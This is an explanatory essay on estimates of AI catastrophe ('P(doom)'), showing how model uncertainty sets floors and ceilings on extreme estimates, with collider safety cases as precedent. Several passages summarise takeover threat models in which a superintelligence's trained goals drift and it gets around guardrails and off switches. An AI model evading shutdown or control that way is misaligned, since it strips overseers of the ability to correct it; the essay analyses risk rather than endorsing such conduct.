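# Why model uncertainty pulls extreme estimates of AI catastrophe toward moderate values

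## What an estimate of AI catastrophe claims

An estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or to humans permanently losing control of it. People informally call this number P(doom), short for "the probability of doom". The term began as shorthand on internet forums around 2009 and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Every such estimate rests on an argument about how AI will develop and what people will do about it, and that argument may be wrong. Forecasters call this possibility model uncertainty.

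Well-informed people give very different estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who helped pioneer the methods behind today's AI systems, puts it below 0.01%, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95%. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He told the New York Times reporter who wrote *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) that the chance was 99.5%.

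In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun argues that engineers can hard-wire a system's objectives so that it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He grants in the same interview that nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human. His low estimate therefore depends on a design that does not yet exist, and presumably on every developer using it once it does. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises the case Yudkowsky makes with Nate Soares. They argue that machine ability has no ceiling at the human level, that the goals developers train into a system will stop mattering once it can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a network they grew rather than designed. In RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), Soares says that nobody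 will be able to control an AI that exceeds human intelligence. This case could also fail, because the trained goals might survive the rewriting or engineers might learn to read the networks in time.

### Probability and odds

Some probabilities come from counting. The rules of the British National Lottery fix the chance that a ticket wins some prize at about one in 4.9, and HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* gets a rough yearly risk of death on the road, about 0.01%, by dividing a million or so deaths by eight billion people. LeCun's upper limit for the end of humanity is about the same. There are no past extinctions by AI to count, so a probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects it to happen. Someone who puts it at 10% is as confident of it as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. The bag is a better comparison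 here than the usual bet, because nobody would survive extinction to collect the winnings.

Shendruk thinks this disqualifies the numbers altogether, calling P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, half agrees. He gives 10–20% himself, but told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports. They are right that none of these figures comes from a data set. But it doesn't follow that the right figure is zero, or that a person can do without one, because anyone who decides how much to worry has already picked a rough number, even if they haven't stated it. The complaint also applies more strongly to some numbers than to others. People can perhaps tell "unlikely" from "likely" by hunch, but it's hard to believe that they can tell one chance in a thousand from one in ten thousand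 that way.

Small differences in the probability of extinction matter. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers points out that cutting that probability by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation, because there are over eight billion people.

Near 0% and 100%, odds are a better measure than percentages of how much evidence an estimate needs. Odds divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't, so 50% is one to one, or even odds, 95% is 19 to one, 99.99% is 9,999 to one, and 0.01% is one to 9,999. The last two are equally far from even odds, in opposite directions, so an undecided person would need equally strong evidence to reach either. Moving from 50% to 99% multiplies the odds by 99, while moving from 99% to 99.99% multiplies them by 101, so the second move takes slightly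 more evidence even though it adds less than one percentage point.

On this scale, LeCun's estimate of 0.01% is much more extreme than Yudkowsky's. It lies more than 500 times further from even odds than 95% does, and about 50 times further than 99.5%. The equally extreme estimate in the other direction is 99.99%, which Axios lists for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. But even odds are only the zero mark on the scale, and people don't have to start there. Someone who thinks that dominant species seldom vanish within a century or so starts well below even odds and needs less evidence to reach 0.01%.

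### Outcome, date and condition

In September 2026, a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set off a week of argument about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several of the statements that circulated. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he expects humans to lose control of it permanently and thinks most people could then die. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

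We can't tell from their statements which of the three is the most worried, because the statements differ in outcome, date and condition, and a comparison needs all of these to match.

The estimates differ first in the outcome they cover, and extinction is the narrowest. Humans could lose control but survive, and things could go really badly through an engineered pandemic without ending humanity or its governments. A broader outcome is at least as probable as any narrower one it includes, so Amodei's 25% may well include a smaller chance of extinction than Hubinger's 10%. Christiano's figures from 2023 show how much the choice of outcome can change one person's estimate. He gave about 50% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% to an AI takeover. Gowers avoids this ambiguity by saying at the start that he means only extinction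 by AI.

Dates are easier to get wrong. Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036. Shendruk, a few lines after quoting him correctly, restates his claim as a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030", which shortens ten years to roughly four. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over ten years would be a little over 4% in the first four, and it would be lower still for anyone who expects most of the danger to come late. Others give no date. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the AI company Stability AI, gives 50% over "an undefined time period". The passing of any given year can't count clearly against such an estimate, and it can't sensibly be compared with Hubinger's.

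An estimate's meaning also depends on its conditions. Christiano's sentence begins with an "if", as does the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose someone gives 50% to catastrophe if superintelligence arrives this century, gives 40% to its arriving, and sees no risk otherwise. That person can honestly report 50% or 20%, depending on whether the question assumes that superintelligence arrives. Christiano also assumes that alignment has not improved, which excludes the cases in which safety research succeeds. Hubinger's figure has no "if", so it has to cover those cases as well.

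LeCun and Yudkowsky expect the same sort of machine but disagree about whether people can keep it under control. LeCun's overall estimate of below 0.01% would be compatible with Yudkowsky's 95% "if anyone builds it" if the chance that anyone builds it were around one in ten thousand. LeCun doesn't believe the chance is that low, since he told an audience at MIT that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain where humans are intelligent. At least one of their arguments must therefore be badly wrong.

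### The number an argument yields and the number a person holds

Even after two people agree on the outcome, the date and the condition, each of them still has two probabilities to distinguish. A risk model is the whole argument behind an estimate, including its theory, assumptions and arithmetic (it is unrelated to "AI models" such as GPT-4, which are AI systems). The model estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the risk model is sound. The probability a person should assign to catastrophe also accounts for the possibility that the risk model is unsound.

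Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the best-known illustration in 2010, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. In his example, a respected forecasting site uses polls and demographic data to model an election, and reports a 999,999,999 in a billion chance that the incumbent will win. Alexander argues that a reader who knows nothing else about the election should be much less sure than that. Political scientists build confused models, programmers leave fatal bugs in their code, and web staff attach the winning figure to the wrong candidate, all far more often than once in a billion times. Nearly all of the remaining chance that the incumbent loses therefore comes from the possibility that the forecast is broken, rather than from the one-in-a-billion upset in the model. Suppose that one such forecast in a thousand is worthless, and that the incumbent has an even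 chance of losing when it is. The incumbent then loses about once in two thousand times, which is half a million times as often as the model estimate implies.

Extreme probabilities can be justified when the method behind them is reliable. Someone with a calculator could sort a thousand odd numbers into primes and non-primes with at most one mistake, and would be right to feel 99.9% sure of each answer. That method has a long record, and every step can be checked. A risk model of superintelligence has no such record, because nobody has built a superintelligence. This is as true of LeCun's model, which relies on guardrails, as it is of Yudkowsky's, which relies on drifting goals.

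A margin of error covers only parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a number inside the model, so it doesn't solve the problem. A competent forecaster, for example, allows for the polls being off by three points. A risk model of LeCun's type can allow for parameter uncertainty too, and doing so can raise a low estimate a lot. Suppose an engineer isn't sure how often hard-wired guardrails lead to catastrophe, and gives equal weight to one in a million, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred. The average is about 0.34%, some 34 times the middle value, because the highest value makes up almost all of the sum.

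But all three rates depend on the assumption that hard-wired guardrails work apart from occasional failures. If nobody can write down an objective that captures what people want to protect, the machine the engineer has in mind will never exist, so it has no failure rate to be unsure about. That is doubt about the model itself, and widening the range of a parameter doesn't account for it. On the other side, Yudkowsky could be quite unsure whether humans would lose control over weeks or over years, and allow for both, without ever having asked whether trained goals really do stop mattering. Readers can't tell from a published range such as 10–25% which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

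An estimate may or may not take other people's opinions into account. Gregory Lewis's 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* uses "by my lights" for a person's credence (degree of belief) when it leaves those opinions out, and "all things considered" when it includes them. In his example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges and still disagree after discussing all the evidence. Adam has no reason to think that the mistake is Beatrice's rather than his own, so Lewis would have both of them adopt 60% as their credence all things considered, while Adam's credence by his own lights stays at 80%.

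Lewis wants people to state their own impression as well as hold an adjusted estimate, so that others don't count the same opinion more than once. Suppose Adam's own impression is 80%, while Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%. The average is about 53%. But if Beatrice announces only the 60% she reached by averaging her impression with Adam's, Charlie will average 80%, 60% and 40% and get 60%, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. Hinton, for example, said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowers it to 10–20% to allow for the people who disagree with him. News reports usually carry only the lower figure, and anyone who averages it with the sceptics' numbers may be counting the sceptics twice.

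Lewis's full thesis is stronger than this. He argues that people should give their own reading of the evidence no more weight than that of any equally qualified person. *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a post that condenses the essay, includes the objection that experts on knowledge may themselves reject this rule, in which case a modest person would have to reject it too. Lewis admits that he has no tidy answer. The distinction does not depend on his thesis or on how much weight a person gives to others' views.

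Adjusting for what others believe is a different correction from Alexander's, which allows for the chance that the model is wrong. Someone who didn't know what anyone else believed would still have to allow for bugs in the election forecast. A person's estimate after both corrections is their all-things-considered estimate, and it is the one that should guide decisions. To get to it from a model estimate, they have to judge how likely the risk model is to be sound, and what they would believe about AI catastrophe if they learned that it wasn't. The remaining questions are how far the chance of error should move a person from the risk model's number, towards what value, and whether it should move people near zero and people near certainty equally.

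## How the chance of error sets a floor and a ceiling

In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. Physicists responded with calculations that put the chance close to zero. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008, published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked how much such calculations should reassure people. They answered with a formula that applies to any estimate based on an argument, including estimates of AI catastrophe.

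Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is a model estimate, which takes the report's argument to be sound. Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, because that would take a further argument about the first one, so the reader has to make the allowance. Write X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound", and P(X | A) for the probability of X if A is true. The reader's probability is then

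P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The sum covers both ways the catastrophe can happen. Either the argument that it is unlikely is sound and it happens anyway, or the argument is flawed and it happens.

The formula is shorter with one letter for each quantity. Let m be the model estimate and r the reliability of the risk model, meaning the probability that it is sound. Let f be the fallback estimate, meaning the probability of catastrophe a person would hold on learning that the risk model had failed. Then

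P = rm + (1 − r)f

P is a weighted average of m and f, so it lies between them. If the person also took other people's opinions into account when setting r and f, P is their all-things-considered estimate.

Ord and colleagues calculate an argument's reliability, r, by multiplying three probabilities: that the background theory is adequate, that the model built from it is adequate if the theory is, and that the calculations are correct. A sound argument needs all three. If the probabilities are 95%, 97% and 99%, r is about 91%. They ask only for adequacy because a false theory can be good enough, as Newton's mechanics is for most purposes. Likewise, a model of AI risk can get some details wrong, and fails only if its mistakes are big enough to spoil the estimate.

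People who write about AI catastrophe rarely give a value for r. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), existing analyses mostly convey their uncertainty through narrative or several scenarios rather than explicit probabilities. Developers' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, have a similar problem. They usually end in a yes-or-no claim, so decision-makers don't know how confident to be in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries to solve this with Assurance 2.0, a method that can express that confidence as a probability, and applies it to the argument that a system is unable to assist cyberattacks. For most published estimates of AI catastrophe, though, readers have to choose r themselves.

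### The two limits

Ord and colleagues consider a report that looks very solid and puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose that the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. Among a billion reports of this quality, each on a different danger, about 999 million would be sound, and we would expect one catastrophe from the dangers they cover. The other million would be flawed, and we would expect a thousand catastrophes from theirs. The chance per report is therefore just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report had been flawed.

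Almost nothing would change if the report had given one in a trillion, or had called the catastrophe impossible. The sound reports would then contribute no catastrophes at all, but the flawed ones would still contribute their thousand. This is the floor. A model estimate can't go below zero, so the term rm can't either, and therefore

P ≥ (1 − r)f

The ceiling comes from the other end of the range. A model estimate can't go above 1, so rm can't exceed r, and therefore

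P ≤ r + (1 − r)f = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − f)

The expression on the right reflects the chance that the risk model has failed and the catastrophe doesn't happen. That chance is (1 − r)(1 − f), so anyone who accepts those values of r and f can put the probability of catastrophe at no more than 1 − (1 − r)(1 − f).

The floor and the ceiling are r apart, because both include (1 − r)f and the risk model's estimate affects only rm, which ranges from 0 to r. Changing the fallback estimate therefore moves both limits by the same amount, while trusting the risk model less brings them closer together. For a risk model with a reliability of 90%, the limits are as follows.

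| Fallback estimate (f) | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 90.01% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 90% | 9% | 99% |

The floor is as far from 0% as the ceiling is from 100% only in the row for 50%. Someone with a fallback estimate of 0.1% can go as low as 0.01%, which is LeCun's upper limit, but can't go much above 90%, however convincing the case for catastrophe seems. Someone with a fallback estimate of 90% can go up to 99% but not below 9%.

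This floor had already appeared in work on certifying nuclear safety software. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider a reactor protection system that has to work when called on. If testers call on it 4,603 times and it never fails, they can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand calls, provided the tests resemble real operation. If the testers are only 99% sure of that, Bloomfield and Littlewood assume the worst case, in which the claim about the software is false whenever the tests are unrepresentative. The doubt about the claim then roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More tests of the same kind can shrink the original 1% towards zero, but they can't reduce the 1% doubt about whether the tests resemble real operation.

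Assuming the worst means setting f at 100%, which makes the floor equal to the whole chance of failure. A regulator may reasonably do this, since too much caution usually causes only delay and expense. But it is a poor way to form a belief about AI, because applying it to LeCun's argument would mean assuming that everyone is certain to die if hard-wired guardrails fail.

### The pull toward the fallback estimate

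Subtracting m from both sides of the formula shows how far the chance of error moves a person:

P − m = (1 − r)(f − m)

With a reliability of 90%, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from m to f. A model estimate of 10% therefore rises to 14% if f is 50%, and falls to 9.1% if f is 1%. The chance of error pulls the estimate toward f, which is 50% only for someone who would think catastrophe as likely as not if the risk model had failed.

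Ord and colleagues agree with the objection that, in general, more uncertainty could lower a probability estimate as well as raise it. But when a report gives an extremely low probability, practically any value of f will be higher, so the reader can tell that the estimate should be raised even without knowing f. They add that, by the same reasoning, doubt about the argument lowers extremely high estimates. Their article discusses only low estimates because it deals with arguments that a disaster is very unlikely.

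The chance of error pulls very low and very high estimates toward the middle, but the size of the correction depends on the fallback estimate, f. If the reliability is 90% and f is 10%, an estimate of 0.01% rises to about 1%, which changes its odds by a factor of about 100. An estimate of 99.99%, which is equally far from even odds, falls to about 91%, which changes its odds by a factor of nearly 1,000. A person with a low fallback estimate therefore has to correct a near-certainty of doom much more than a near-certainty of safety. If f is 90%, the near-certainty of safety needs the larger correction.

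Estimates in the middle of the range hardly move when errors are rare. Ord and colleagues point out that a correction of 0.001 percentage points takes an estimate of 10% to 10.001%, but doubles an estimate of 0.001% to 0.002%. They have scientific calculations in mind, though, and a risk model of superintelligence is presumably much less reliable. If a model is 90% reliable, even a 10% estimate can move by several percentage points, as it did above.

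The source of f therefore matters, and it is easy to get wrong. A failed argument for safety doesn't show that AI is dangerous. If LeCun's hard-wired guardrails couldn't work, developers might find another method, governments might stop them from building the machine, or the machine might be harmless for reasons nobody had thought of. The fallback estimate has to average over all of these possibilities and the bad outcomes.

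Rival risk models enter the calculation through this average. LeCun's and Yudkowsky's models can't both be sound, so the probabilities a person gives them can't add up to more than 100%. A person might give LeCun's model 90%, Yudkowsky's 2%, and the possibility that both are wrong 8%. Suppose they put the chance of catastrophe at 95% if Yudkowsky's model is right and 5% if neither is. Their fallback estimate if they rejected LeCun's model is 23%, and their overall estimate is about 2.3%. Yudkowsky's model accounts for 1.9 of those 2.3 percentage points, even though this person thinks it is almost certainly wrong.

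With LeCun's 0.01% as the model estimate and the same reliability of 90%, the overall estimate is only 0.019% if f is instead 0.1%, which is not moderate. Model uncertainty leads to moderate estimates only if the fallback estimate is moderate, and people need a separate reason for choosing a moderate fallback.

### Extreme probabilities that survive

A ticket holder can be extremely confident of losing the lottery without anyone thinking them overconfident. Ord and colleagues agree that low probabilities can be worked out systematically, and cite Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery otherwise. But a person's understanding of a lottery might also be wrong, so it may seem odd that the floor doesn't apply to lotteries.

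Alexander explains in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* that an error is as likely to count against a given ticket holder as in his favour. Suppose Bob has one of ten million tickets. The draw may be rigged, in which case the usual account of how the winner emerges is badly wrong. But there is no more reason to think that someone rigged it for Bob than for anybody else, so his chance if it was rigged is still one in ten million. In the formula, f equals m, so f − m is zero and the estimate doesn't change, even if the chance of a rigged draw is one half. AI catastrophe has no such symmetry, because nobody can list ten million equally likely futures of which it is just one.

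Rules of thumb that forbid extreme probabilities are also arbitrary. In the forum thread *AGB's Shortform*, AGB challenges another user's advice to hesitate before going above 99%, asking whether 99% would look like a natural stopping point if people counted probability in millionths. AGB adds that conjunctions force everyone to be extremely confident about something. Anyone who gives each of 20 independent coin tosses a 50% chance of heads has to give 20 heads in a row less than one chance in a million. This is correct, but it depends on the tosses being independent. Human extinction is also a conjunction, of about eight billion deaths, and multiplying the chances of those deaths together would be a mistake, because whatever killed the first billion people could well kill the rest.

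In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky offers a test for whether a probability is too extreme. Being 99.9999% confident of a claim, he says, implies that you could make a million equally fraught statements and be wrong about once. Making that many statements would take about a year at one every 20 seconds, 16 hours a day. He would not claim this level of confidence that the Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world. The post *Advancing Certainty* quotes him and argues that people in his circle have become so afraid of overconfidence that they overcorrect.

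One common way to overcorrect is to mistake the chance that an argument is flawed for the chance of catastrophe. A reader who believes that one safety argument in a thousand is flawed may conclude that the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. That is right only if f is 100%. In Ord and colleagues' example, the same chance of failure leads to a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, because when an argument that something won't happen is flawed, the thing usually doesn't happen anyway.

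A floor on the chance of catastrophe gives no reason to avoid an action when the alternative has the same floor. Otherwise people could never drop a pencil, or do anything else, because nobody can completely rule out that doing so will somehow destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so. The expected losses therefore cancel, even though the chance of catastrophe stays slightly above zero either way.

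To tell which dangers deserve attention, a person therefore has to look at the mechanism. Sandberg tries to draw the line in *It is hard not to write satire* (2008). He gives black holes at the collider a very low probability, but a much higher one than killer tomatoes, because black holes fit physical theories that nobody has yet ruled out. He admits that this test fails when the stakes are global, because there are then so many barely possible dangers, with such vague boundaries, that "we no longer have a rational way of telling what we can safely ignore". AI catastrophe is on the serious side of his line, because Yudkowsky and Soares propose a mechanism, whether or not it is convincing. The losses therefore don't cancel automatically, although going without advanced AI might also be dangerous.

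### Doubting the correction, and making it only once

The formula itself rests on an argument, and that argument may be wrong too. Ord and colleagues raise this against themselves and put a deliberately pessimistic number on it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, and only a 10% chance that readers should raise it to one in a million. The average is

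0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or about one in ten million. Readers who think the authors are probably wrong should still end up at about a hundred times the report's figure.

For estimates of AI catastrophe, the same self-doubt multiplies the chance of failure, 1 − r, by the chance that the correction is right. If both are 10%, the chance of failure becomes 1%. With a fallback estimate of 10%, the floor then drops from 1% to 0.1% and the ceiling rises from 91% to 99.1%. This loosens the limits but doesn't remove them, and the 99.5% that Yudkowsky gave the New York Times is still above the ceiling. A person could also be wrong in the other direction, by trusting the risk model too much in the first place.

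A worse mistake is to correct an estimate that somebody has already corrected. The formula turns m, the estimate if the risk model is sound, into P, which allows for the chance that it isn't. Using P in place of m counts the same doubt twice. If m is 0.01%, the reliability is 90% and the fallback estimate is 10%, the first correction gives 1.0%, a second gives 1.9%, and a third gives 2.7%. Further corrections would keep moving the result toward 10%, whatever the starting estimate, until the risk model had almost no effect on it.

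A calculation like the one in the report on the unnamed catastrophe clearly gives m, but it is often unclear whether a person's P(doom) is m. The people quoted in the news are mostly saying what they believe, and they may have allowed for error before they spoke. Lewis writes in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that he rarely sees anyone outside two small online communities distinguish a personal impression from an adjusted estimate, and people probably just as rarely separate out their allowance for model error. A reader who suspects that a forecaster trusted their risk model too much would need to go back to m and redo the sum with a lower r, but often the forecaster has published only the final figure.

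The formula is still useful in that case, because it can run backwards. Take the final estimate P as given and ask how much chance of failure it leaves room for. The floor is P ≥ (1 − r)f, and dividing by f gives

1 − r ≤ P / f

Suppose somebody's final estimate is 0.01%, but they would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if their risk model failed. The chance of failure can then be at most 0.1%, so they have to be at least 99.9% sure that the model is sound. This limit assumes that the model's own estimate is zero, and they would have to be even more sure if it were higher. For a very high final estimate P, the ceiling limits the chance of failure, 1 − r, to at most (1 − P) / (1 − f), where f is the estimate if the model fails.

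The inversion doesn't correct any estimate, so it can't count the same doubt twice. It also doesn't require an exact value for r, which may not exist. Ord wrote in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog that preceded the article, that the real chance of a collider disaster was impossible to calculate precisely. When a commenter asked what a better risk assessment would contain, he replied that he wanted honesty about how useful the official numbers were, more than a precise figure. In the later article, he and his co-authors granted, for the sake of argument, that the official safety case had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed. They then used the inequality to work out how unlikely a disaster would still have to be, if the case were flawed, for the collider to be worth running.

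### Several arguments for the same conclusion

Someone who wants to defend an extreme estimate can move the limits apart by making the risk model more reliable, for instance by having others repeat the calculations. Ord and colleagues recommend this, and also suggest dividing the assessors into a blue team that estimates the risk objectively and a red team that tries to demonstrate it. But repeating the calculations helps little if the model's weak point is its theory. In the example with chances of 95%, 97% and 99%, perfect arithmetic would raise the reliability only from 91% to 92%.

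The other way is to find a second argument that supports the same conclusion by itself. Ord and colleagues note that a new argument reduces the chance that all the arguments fail, as long as it is independent of the old one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe engineers who want to show that a program contains no leftover code that could never properly run. Testing makes them 95% confident, and an analysis of the code makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the engineers can multiply the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% to get a combined doubt of 0.5%.

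Multiplying like this can produce extremely small probabilities. In his 2008 post, Sandberg counts about seven independent arguments in a paper rebutting the fear that the collider's liquid helium might explode. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that all seven fail is one in 10²¹. Even if each has a one in a hundred chance of failing, the combined chance is one in 10¹⁴. Very low estimates, such as this one, can therefore be justified.

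But it's hard to take 10⁻²¹ literally, because it too comes from an argument, which assumes that the seven arguments are independent. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that they share a flaw that defeats them all, the chance that they all fail is at least one in a million, which is a million billion times higher. Sandberg applies similar reasoning to people in the same post. He thinks the couple of billion religious believers who disagree with him count for much less than their number suggests, because they didn't form their beliefs independently.

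Bloomfield and Littlewood calculated how much a second argument adds to confidence in a safety claim, depending on how independent its assumptions are from those of the first. In their example, each argument would give 90% confidence if its assumptions were true, and each set of assumptions has a 10% chance of being false. One argument alone then gives 81% confidence. Adding a second raises this to 89.1% if the two sets of assumptions are independent, so that both are false only 1% of the time. If both are false 5% of the time, confidence is 85.5%, and if they are always false together, it stays at 81%. They think full independence is usually too much to hope for. An engineer who discovers that one assumption was wrong learns that they understand the system less well than they thought, and should trust their other assumptions less.

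When engineers aren't sure that testing and code analysis are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence of 99.5% by the engineers' confidence that the two methods are diverse enough. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, and they conclude that a second method adds little when its independence is in doubt. That figure is fine as a cautious bound, but it can't be right as a degree of belief, because testing alone already gave 95% and a second method shouldn't make anyone less confident. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule for completely overlapping arguments, the engineers keep the confidence that the stronger one provides, which here is 95%. Giving 99.5% a weight of 90% and 95% a weight of 10% yields about 99%.

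A second argument for a low estimate of AI catastrophe lowers the floor by reducing f, the fallback estimate. Suppose someone's estimate is very low because they think hard-wired guardrails will hold. Their argument is 90% reliable and their fallback estimate is 10%, so their floor is 1%. They then find a second argument, that operators will switch off any system that misbehaves, which also has a 10% chance of failing. If the two are independent, the off switch is still 90% likely to work when the guardrails fail. The fallback estimate drops to about 1%, and the floor to 0.1%.

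Both arguments, though, assume that a machine more capable than its makers won't find a way around what they have built. Suppose this shared assumption accounts for half of each argument's chance of failure. If the guardrails fail, there is then a 50% chance that the assumption was false, in which case the off switch fails too. The switch could also fail for separate reasons, so it fails in about 53% of the cases where the guardrails do. This makes the floor about 0.53%, more than five times what it would be if the two failed independently. A person whose original 10% already took the off switch into account gets no reduction from it, because they have already used that argument.

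## How often confident estimates turn out wrong

The less reliable a risk model is, the closer together its floor and ceiling are. Nobody can directly measure the reliability of a risk model of superintelligence, so people can only look at how often similar work has failed. The failure rates for published papers, safety reports, predictions of disaster and judgments that experts were nearly certain of range from about one in 1,000 to more than one in three. The floor and ceiling therefore depend heavily on which of these an argument about AI most resembles.

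### Errors in published science

Journals retract papers that turn out to have serious flaws, so the retraction rate is a rough minimum for how often published arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles from over 5,000 journals, which found that journals had retracted only about six papers in every 100,000. But few people check the papers in obscure journals, so the study's researchers also estimated what the rate would be if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They got between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Some retractions are for fraud, but honest mistakes accounted for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002.

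Even the adjusted rate probably understates the chance of failure, 1 − r. Journals retract a paper only when its flaw is serious and easy for other scientists to see, so many flawed papers stay in print. A risk model of superintelligence also rests on far less data than a typical biomedical paper.

People make mistakes surprisingly often, even in arithmetic. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though such mistakes can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Most were rounding or copying errors, and presumably few changed a paper's conclusion. Ord and colleagues consider one in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a single simple calculation.

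Checking the arithmetic doesn't help if the model has left something out. In March 1954, American scientists detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, in the Castle Bravo test. They had predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but it was 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their range covered only the reactions they had thought of. They had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

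Lord Kelvin's mistake was harder to avoid than the one in 1954, when a reviewer could have asked about lithium-7. Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times his upper limit. His estimate left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. A risk model of superintelligence could likewise omit something a reviewer could point out or something nobody knows yet. But both cases are famous because the scientists were wrong, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

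### The safety case for particle colliders

The closest precedents for LeCun's kind of argument are physicists' reports explaining why a new particle collider wouldn't destroy the Earth. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would make a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert everything it touched into the same kind of matter.

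Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Busza and colleagues pointed out that the Moon has survived them. Dar and colleagues argued that strangelets made in space would end up inside stars and make them explode, and that astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. They put the risk at less than two in a billion for each year the collider runs.

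Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument about exploding stars. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the risk Dar and colleagues calculated.

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and found several gaps in the steps. The collider uses gold, but the Moon's surface is rich in iron, and collisions between very heavy nuclei are rare there. If only those collisions produce dangerous strangelets, the Moon's survival puts no useful limit on the risk. Busza and colleagues noted this in their analysis but left it out of their summary. Dar and colleagues called their limit "fool-proof", but they had assumed that a strangelet would last long enough to end up in a star. A strangelet that lasted only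 a day would decay harmlessly in space but could still destroy the Earth if a collider made it. These gaps didn't affect the separate theoretical arguments that dangerous strangelets don't exist or that colliders can't make them.

Kent (2003) also showed, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, that the physicists had misread their own numbers. In the first version of their report, Busza and colleagues wrote that a limit on the risk as weak as one in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But their limit was two in 100 million for each ten years of running, which adds up to 100% over 500 million years, so it could not show that running the collider that long was safe.

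After Kent objected, Busza and colleagues withdrew their claim and relied on the theoretical arguments instead. By then the US government had authorised the experiments, partly because of the first version of their paper. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never sought new approval based on the revised version.

The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a deeper flaw in the safety argument. People can only live on planets that still exist, so even if collisions in space sometimes destroyed planets and stars, the survivors would see an intact Moon and sky and conclude that such collisions were safe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and got a limit of less than one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the one it replaced. The conclusion held up even though the argument for it was flawed, which is why the formula separates the chance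 that a risk model fails from the fallback estimate.

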